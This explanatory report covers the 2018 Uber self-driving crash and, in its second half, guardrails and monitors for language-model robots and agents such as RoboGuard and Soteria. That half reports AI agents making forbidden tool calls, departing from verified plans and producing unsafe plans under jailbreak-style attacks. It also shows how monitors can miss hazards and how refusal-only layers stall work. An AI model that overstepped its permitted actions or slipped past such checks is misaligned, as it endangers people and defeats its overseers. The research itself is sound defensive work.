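On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which could have served as a safety layer beneath Uber's planner, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the planner was driving. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

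### From first detection to impact

Uber's software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was in the right-hand through lane at 44 mph, about 20 metres per second. She was crossing from the car's left, away from any crosswalk.

The program predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its class. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It gave objects classed as "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the program stopped using the object's earlier positions.

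| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between left lane and stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
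| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Judges a collision imminent, holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | The operator takes the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had lost a little speed only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

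The program did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. Its plan to steer right also depended on treating her as stationary, but she was walking in that direction.

### The one-second delay

Uber called the delay *action suppression*. It applied when avoiding a collision would require braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. The program then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but no sound played when it began.

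If the danger remained, the program braked up to its limits only if this would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

When the program judged the collision imminent, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The table gives a rough estimate, based on the recorded speeds, of how fast the car would have been going at the point of impact if stronger braking had begun at once.

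| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What actually happened | 39 mph |
| Uber's limits at the time, without the delay | 30 mph |
| Same maximum braking, increasing four times as fast | 22 mph |
| The car's full braking, available instantly | Stops about 1.5 metres short |

The delay was only part of the problem. Under Uber's limits, the brakes took more than a second to reach their permitted maximum. To stop the car before it reached Herzberg, the program would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, when it still predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

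### Why Volvo's braking was off

Volvo's system, called City Safety, could warn the driver and brake for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. It worked normally when a person drove the car. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Volvo gave Uber the access it needed to deactivate the system automatically when Uber's program took over. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons why the systems could not run together:

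- Their radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals.
- The brake module had no rule for choosing between commands from City Safety and from Uber's program.

Streetsblog California's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) reports that Uber gave a similar explanation, saying that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver and that the car's braking was incompatible with the self-driving system at the time.

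Uber limited its own program's emergency braking because of false alarms. According to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, the aim was to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The two decisions had different reasons, but together they left the car with no automatic system that would brake hard in this situation.

### What Volvo's system might have done

Volvo simulated the crash with City Safety active. It could not reconstruct Herzberg's movement exactly, so it ran 20 variations of her walking speed and crossing angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the driver did nothing, the car slowed enough in 17 runs for her to walk out of its path, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

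Volvo chose the variations and did not weight them by probability, so these results do not mean that she had an 85% chance of escaping unharmed. The simulation also assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking steadily in a straight line. City Safety's stated upper limit for pedestrians was 43 mph, and the car was travelling slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began.

In independent tests, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that the emergency braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

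Volvo's warning could have mattered as much as its braking. It would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 48 metres away and needed about 22 metres to stop with full braking. An operator who reacted within about 1.3 seconds could have stopped in time. Uber's program issued its alert 2.3 seconds later than Volvo's would have sounded.

### Why the operator was not an independent safety layer

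Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to cover these gaps. Operators had to watch the road, keep their hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. On this trip, the operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down toward the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and up about 1 second before it.

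An attentive operator would probably have had enough time to prevent the crash. The NTSB estimated that she would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin responding. But she would have had to see the danger before the program detected it. Uber's design gave her one second to take over, starting when the car was 22 metres away. Full braking needed about 21 metres, so she would have had almost no time to react.

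The operator's attention also depended on the system she supervised. People monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails, which is called *automation complacency*. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. A better planner can therefore make its human supervisor worse at catching the remaining failures, but it does not have this effect on a braking program.

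Uber had weakened this safeguard further. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two people to one so that it could put more test cars on the road. The remaining operator also had to record unusual events on a tablet, which meant looking away from the road. Uber had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings. It still caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, so Uber already knew that distraction was a risk.

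### False braking and competing commands

Uber had good reason to worry about false alarms. Suppose a car travelling at 45 mph brakes at 7 metres per second squared for an obstacle that does not exist. If another car is following one second behind, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, it will hit the first car at a relative speed of about 23 mph. Auto GCAS ranks avoiding interference above preventing collisions partly for the same reason.

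Uber's records are consistent with this concern. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The records do not show how many of these followed unnecessary braking. The system's changing classifications of Herzberg also show how unstable its perception could be. A one-second wait would filter out many brief errors.

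The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be technically reasonable in a system under development. It objected that Uber had combined the delay with a design that would not brake just to lessen an impact, and had removed other protections. Uber could have reduced the danger without letting every false alarm cause an emergency stop. The software could have alerted the operator immediately and braked moderately while it checked the hazard, or Uber could have tested at lower speeds until a second braking system was available.

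A second braking system also needs a rule for conflicting commands. If the car always follows the stronger braking command, it fails to brake only when both systems miss the danger, but a false alarm from either can stop it. If both systems must agree before the car brakes, it makes fewer false stops but misses more dangers. If the car always follows the planner, the lower system cannot correct the planner's mistakes.

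In Tempe, Volvo's system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact, while Uber's program was planning to steer around Herzberg. A rule that required the two systems to agree, or that gave the planner priority, would have blocked the braking. A rule that followed the stronger command would have allowed it, but would also have had to cover steering, because a tyre has limited grip and a car that is braking fully has little left for turning.

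### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had moved its radars to a different frequency, and Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on while Uber's program drove. The two companies had also agreed on which system takes priority when both command braking. The NTSB says only that the choice depends on the circumstances, so outsiders cannot judge whether the rule is safe. But engineers were able to solve the incompatibility within about nine months of the crash.

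Uber also changed its own program:

- It removed action suppression and allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash.
- It let the braking increase by 20 metres per second squared each second instead of 5.
- It kept an object's past positions when its classification changed.
- It allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. The result is encouraging, but the simulation tested the new software on the same crash that had exposed the old software's faults.

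Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so that result does not show that the program could safely do without the delay at 45 mph. Uber also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds.

### What the Board recommended

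The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Visual Expert, a human factors website, objects that these factors omit the automated system's faults, including the one-second delay. The criticism applies to the formal statement of cause, but the Board separately found that the braking design and the disabling of Volvo's system increased the risk.

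The Board made six recommendations. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to require safety self-assessments from companies testing automated cars and to evaluate them. It asked Arizona to require applications for such tests and have experts review them, and asked an association of state motor vehicle agencies to encourage other states to do the same. It also asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system. The Board did not specifically recommend requiring test cars to keep an independent braking system active.

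NHTSA (2020) declined to make the assessments mandatory because developers had not agreed on how to evaluate the information. In April 2026, the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still listed NHTSA's response as unacceptable and both Arizona recommendations as awaiting a response. The Board closed its recommendation to Uber in 2024, after another developer bought the self-driving unit, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

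The Board considered disabled braking again after two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's partial driving automation. The NTSB (2026) found no record of braking by the driver or the system just before either crash. ArcaMax reports that drivers could switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, though Ford said the braking system was not found to be a factor and that newer versions require it to be on. The Board asked Ford to require active emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is in use. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on keeping such systems active during partial automation.

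A separate federal rule will require automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians, on new cars. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the agency's head as saying that the technology had progressed less than expected and manufacturers needed time to make it reliable and trusted. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and said it would further endanger road users.

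## RoboGuard: checking a language model's robot plans against rules

Volvo's system needed little more than Elaine Herzberg's position and movement to brake for her. Those measurements are not enough when a robot takes its orders through a *language model*, an AI system trained on text. The robot accepts instructions that its designers never listed, and an action may be dangerous because of what it means in context. For example, parking in front of an emergency exit can block people's escape without breaking any stopping-distance rule. Even stopping, the usual fallback for a ground robot, is unsafe if the robot stops in the exit.

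The position paper *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* distinguishes *action safety* (physical limits) from *decision safety* (whether an action suits the situation). It adds a third category for people's intentions and norms. Stopping distances and recoverable regions address only action safety.

RoboGuard is a safety layer for decisions. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe how it works:

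1. Before operation, people supply general safety rules and a description of the robot.
2. During operation, a second language model reads these rules and the robot's current map, and writes specific rules for this place as logical formulas.
3. A conventional program compares the planner's proposal with the formulas. If they conflict, it computes a permitted plan that keeps as much of the proposal as possible.

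The second model is called the *root of trust* because every later step relies on its formulas. It does not receive the user's instructions, so a user cannot prompt it to write weaker rules.

### From a sentence to a formula

The formulas use *linear temporal logic*, which describes sequences of events. It adds operators such as G ("at every step") and U ("until") to ordinary logical statements such as "the robot is at the door".

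Suppose the general rule is "do not block emergency exits", and the map of an office includes a storeroom, a lobby and a door labelled as an emergency exit. The second model has to connect the rule with the label and might write

G ¬goto(exit_door),

which means that at no step may the robot go to that door. The formula is stricter than the sentence, since it also forbids a brief visit that blocks nobody.

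Suppose a user asks the robot to collect a crate from the storeroom, leave it by the back door and return to the lobby. The back door is the emergency exit. The checking program turns the formula into an automaton with two states, "no violation" and "violation", and feeds it the plan one step at a time.

| Step | Proposed action | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | goto(storeroom) | No violation |
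| 2 | goto(exit_door) | Violation |
| 3 | goto(lobby) | Violation |

The third action is harmless, but the automaton cannot leave the violation state, because a later step cannot undo the visit. The program therefore looks for the permitted sequence closest to the proposal. In this case it omits the second step, so the robot returns to the lobby with the crate.

Other rules depend on order. "Stay out of the construction area until you have passed the checkpoint" becomes

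¬goto(construction) U checkpoint.

The same area is then forbidden early in a plan and allowed later. The automaton tracks this by changing state at the checkpoint.

### Results with and without the layer

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a real robot, using instructions designed to defeat the planner's own safety training. The harmful goals included hurting people and blocking emergency exits. RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from more than 92% to below 3%, without reducing performance on safe plans. The rate stayed low even when attackers adapted to the defence. Having the second model reason step by step before writing the formulas improved the results.

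Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *GARV*, found that RoboGuard's checking program takes an average of 0.54 milliseconds per plan. That figure excludes the time taken by the language model that writes the formulas, which has no comparable time limit. RoboGuard can therefore check a plan before the robot acts on it, but the robot still needs a faster layer to respond when a person steps in front of it.

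Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) obtained much worse results for RoboGuard in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. They compared it with their own design, SafeGate, and with SELP, which derives temporal-logic constraints from the user's command. They also asked the language model GPT-4o to judge the commands directly.

| Method | Unsafe commands authorised, of 100 | Safe commands authorised, of 83 |
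|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | 39 | 62 |
| SELP | 26 | 71 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 43 |
| SafeGate | 0 | 77 |

In another simulation, RoboGuard authorised 28 of 30 hazardous tasks. Many of these were dangerous because of missing information or later consequences. For example, a request to bring someone a bottle breaks no obvious rule, but nobody has said what is in it. Unlike SafeGate, RoboGuard cannot ask for the missing information before it decides.

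The comparison is limited because Obi and colleagues created both SafeGate and the benchmark, and because they tested the systems on commands and scene descriptions, while RoboGuard is meant to check finished plans. The results still suggest that the 3% figure applies to the kinds of hazard RoboGuard's rules anticipate and could be far higher for others.

SafeGate depends on a language model in a similar way. Its model lists possible hazards, and a fixed procedure matches them to safety conditions that people wrote. The procedure then authorises the command, rejects it or requests more information. If the model misses a hazard, the procedure has nothing to match and authorises the command by default.

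### What the proof covers

In its last step, RoboGuard can determine exactly whether a list of actions complies with a formula. Even if the list complies, the robot is safe only if the formulas express the rules correctly, the map is accurate, and the actions do what their names suggest.

A Simplex proof also depends on a model and sensors, but engineers write and verify its switching rule before operation. In RoboGuard, an unverified language model writes the rules while the robot is working, so part of the safety layer has the same weakness as the planner it checks.

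If the second model overlooks the exit sign in the office example, it writes no formula for that door and the whole plan passes. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban et al., 2026) found that formulas written in a single unchecked pass can be incomplete or wrong when instructions are long. In one of its examples, RoboGuard accepted a plan that left an oven on with its door open. The chance of an error also grows with the number of formulas. If each formula has a 99% chance of being right and a scene needs 20 of them, the chance that all are right is about 82%, assuming independent errors.

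Taheri and colleagues' alternative, RuleGraph, splits an instruction into parts, discards the harmful ones, makes a separate plan for each relevant rule, and then merges the plans. None of the attacks in their tests succeeded, and on 97 long instructions the robot completed the legitimate part 84% of the time. But a language model also judges whether each plan obeys the rules, so RuleGraph gives up the exact check. RuleGraph withholds the planner's explanation of why its plan is safe from the judging model, so that a persuasive argument can't influence the verdict.

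A formula about an exit does not protect anyone if the robot's perception system has labelled that exit as an ordinary door on the map. The checking program cannot detect the mistake because it works only from the labels.

Das and colleagues found that RoboGuard can accept an unsafe plan even when the formula and the map are both right. They asked a robot to go to a laboratory when the route led through a forbidden construction area. The plan's only action was goto(laboratory), and RoboGuard accepted it because the plan did not mention the construction area. The navigation program would then have driven the robot through that area.

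Das and colleagues paired RoboGuard with a language-model planner in 14 cases. The second model wrote the intended formula every time, but two plans passed despite containing a hidden route through the construction area. Five other cases produced no verdict because the planner and the checker used different formats for an "inspect" action. The tests used fixed maps and no physical robot, and some cases were designed to expose this problem, so the results do not measure how often it would occur in practice.

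Their remedy, GARV, expands each action into all the routes the navigation program might take and checks every one. If two routes are equally short and only one avoids the construction area, the plan fails the check because the robot might take the other. When the navigation program can follow a specified route, GARV looks for the shortest safe one. For a simple no-go area, deleting the area from the map and finding the shortest remaining route worked just as well in all 90 comparisons. GARV's extra steps are useful mainly for rules that depend on order and for checking robots whose routes can't be specified.

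### The case for trusting a second model

The main argument for RoboGuard's design is that the language model that writes the formulas never sees the instructions given to the planning model, so an attacker can't influence the formulas by rewording those instructions. A check that reads the planner's arguments lacks this protection. The attacker can still search for a harmful plan that the formulas fail to rule out, and separating the models' inputs doesn't prevent mistakes that occur without an attack.

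In RoboGuard, people write general rules and the model applies them to each place. People could instead write every rule in advance, as they did for the LAAS request checker. That is practical for a rover with a fixed list of services but not for a robot that may enter any building.

Several members of the RoboGuard team have since addressed errors in perception. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, which needs no map in advance. A vision-language model takes images from the robot's camera and describes safe and unsafe regions in phrases such as "on the floor" or "around the wet floor sign". A second program finds those regions in the image and projects them onto a grid of the ground.

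CORE estimates how likely each grid cell is to be safe from successive observations. If 17 of the 20 points in a cell look safe, the estimated chance that the cell is safe is 85%, so a threshold of 90% would put it off limits. A control barrier function then keeps the robot inside the permitted cells. In tests, CORE prevented nearly five times as many unsafe plans as methods without this kind of reasoning.

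CORE guarantees that the robot stays in the safe region with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ includes the risk that the camera and the model fail to detect a danger. The robot must detect an unsafe region before entering it. The probability is an average over many environments, and part of δ is reserved for environments where detection does not work at all. If δ is 5% and 2 percentage points of it are reserved for such environments, the guarantee could hold even if the robot never recognised the hazard in one building out of 50.

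### Checking the rules before enforcing them

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends treating a language model as an assistant that drafts specifications, and independently checking that each draft is consistent, can be satisfied and matches the system's requirements. Several 2026 designs do this for *software agents*, language models that act by calling programs such as a booking system. These agents' actions are easier to formalise than a robot's because each call has a name, inputs and a recorded result.

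*NOMOS* (2026) uses a language model to turn written policies into rules but treats those rules as untrusted, so a program checks them for structural defects before they take effect. When the researchers removed one of these checks, attacks succeeded in 2% to 14% of test pairs, depending on the task set. The method works well for actions such as payments, where the user names the recipient, but is too restrictive for open-ended messaging, where an agent often has to find the recipient by reading.

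Two other systems use Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. *LEANGUARD* (2026) proves that its gate for tool calls exactly matches the policy's temporal-logic meaning. In its tests, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the gate and none with it. *Tether* (2026) checks the policy itself. A user states what must never happen, such as secret data reaching the agent, and a language model tries to prove that the policy prevents it in sequences of any length. A model is acceptable here because Lean rejects faulty proofs. The user still has to think of the right property to check.

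*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) also verifies the plan. One airline rule allows an agent to cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not already flown. Suppose the agent plans to look up the reservation, confirm that it was booked less than 24 hours ago and cancel it. Dafny, a verification program, finds that the plan omits the flight check and rejects it before the agent has called any tool. The agent can then repair the plan, with up to eight retries in the experiments.

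A second check runs during operation because the agent may depart from its plan. A monitor examines each call and blocks any that would break a rule, and the agent then uses the verified plan to find another way forward. In one experiment with 50 airline tasks, plan verification alone left 12 violations, and adding the monitor reduced them to zero.

Over 207 tasks and four language models, Soteria had no violations, while no competing method complied in more than 93% of tasks on any benchmark. The score used the same formulas that the monitor enforced, so the result shows that the monitor works, but not that the formulas capture the airline's policy. People spent a few hours per benchmark checking the formulas, but He and colleagues still had to correct some and add others while auditing the results.

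The effect on useful work is more informative. The table shows this effect for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model tested. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking a rule.

| Tasks | Success, best other method | Success, Soteria | Cost per task, no safety layer | Cost per task, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 56.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Retail | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
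| Files and documents | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

A safety layer that only refuses can leave an agent stuck, and the verified plan appears to solve much of that problem for airline and retail tasks. On file and document tasks, the agent without any layer completed 30.2% when counting runs that violated rules, so compliance still reduced task completion there.

### Solvers, panels and fallback controllers

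Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) argue in *GURU* that language models have no place in automating consequential safety decisions. In their system, learned components propose actions, a rules engine can veto any that exceed hard limits, and a validated physics program makes the final decision. They describe this as Simplex applied across a hierarchy. The design suits problems that have validated equations, such as predicting whether two satellites will collide, but no equation determines whether a crate by a door is a hazard.

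The evidence for GURU is also mostly about its usefulness. In aerodynamics, for example, its workflow raised the share of simulations of new aircraft shapes that reached a stable answer from under 1% to 74%. It coordinated teams of up to 200 simulated aircraft, and its use in controlling a nuclear reactor is still a proposal.

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, take nearly the opposite approach and have a panel of language models approve or reject changes that an agent wants to make to cloud computing systems, such as deleting old backups. A single model approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, and the panel approved 0.3%, with a typical delay of 1.5 to 4 seconds. He and Yu do not claim to prove that approved changes are safe. They require a mix of model families, because models trained on similar data may make the same mistake, and they estimate how often the models' errors coincide.

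Simplex switching is also used with learned driving models. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) monitors a model that turns camera images and text into a driving path. If the path conflicts with the navigation command, such as by turning the wrong way, a conventional rule-based driver takes over. Unlike most Simplex monitors, this one checks the meaning of the path rather than the distance to other vehicles. The experiment was run in a simulator, where the fallback driver had a detailed map and the true position of every other vehicle, whereas on a real road it would have to work from its own sensors.
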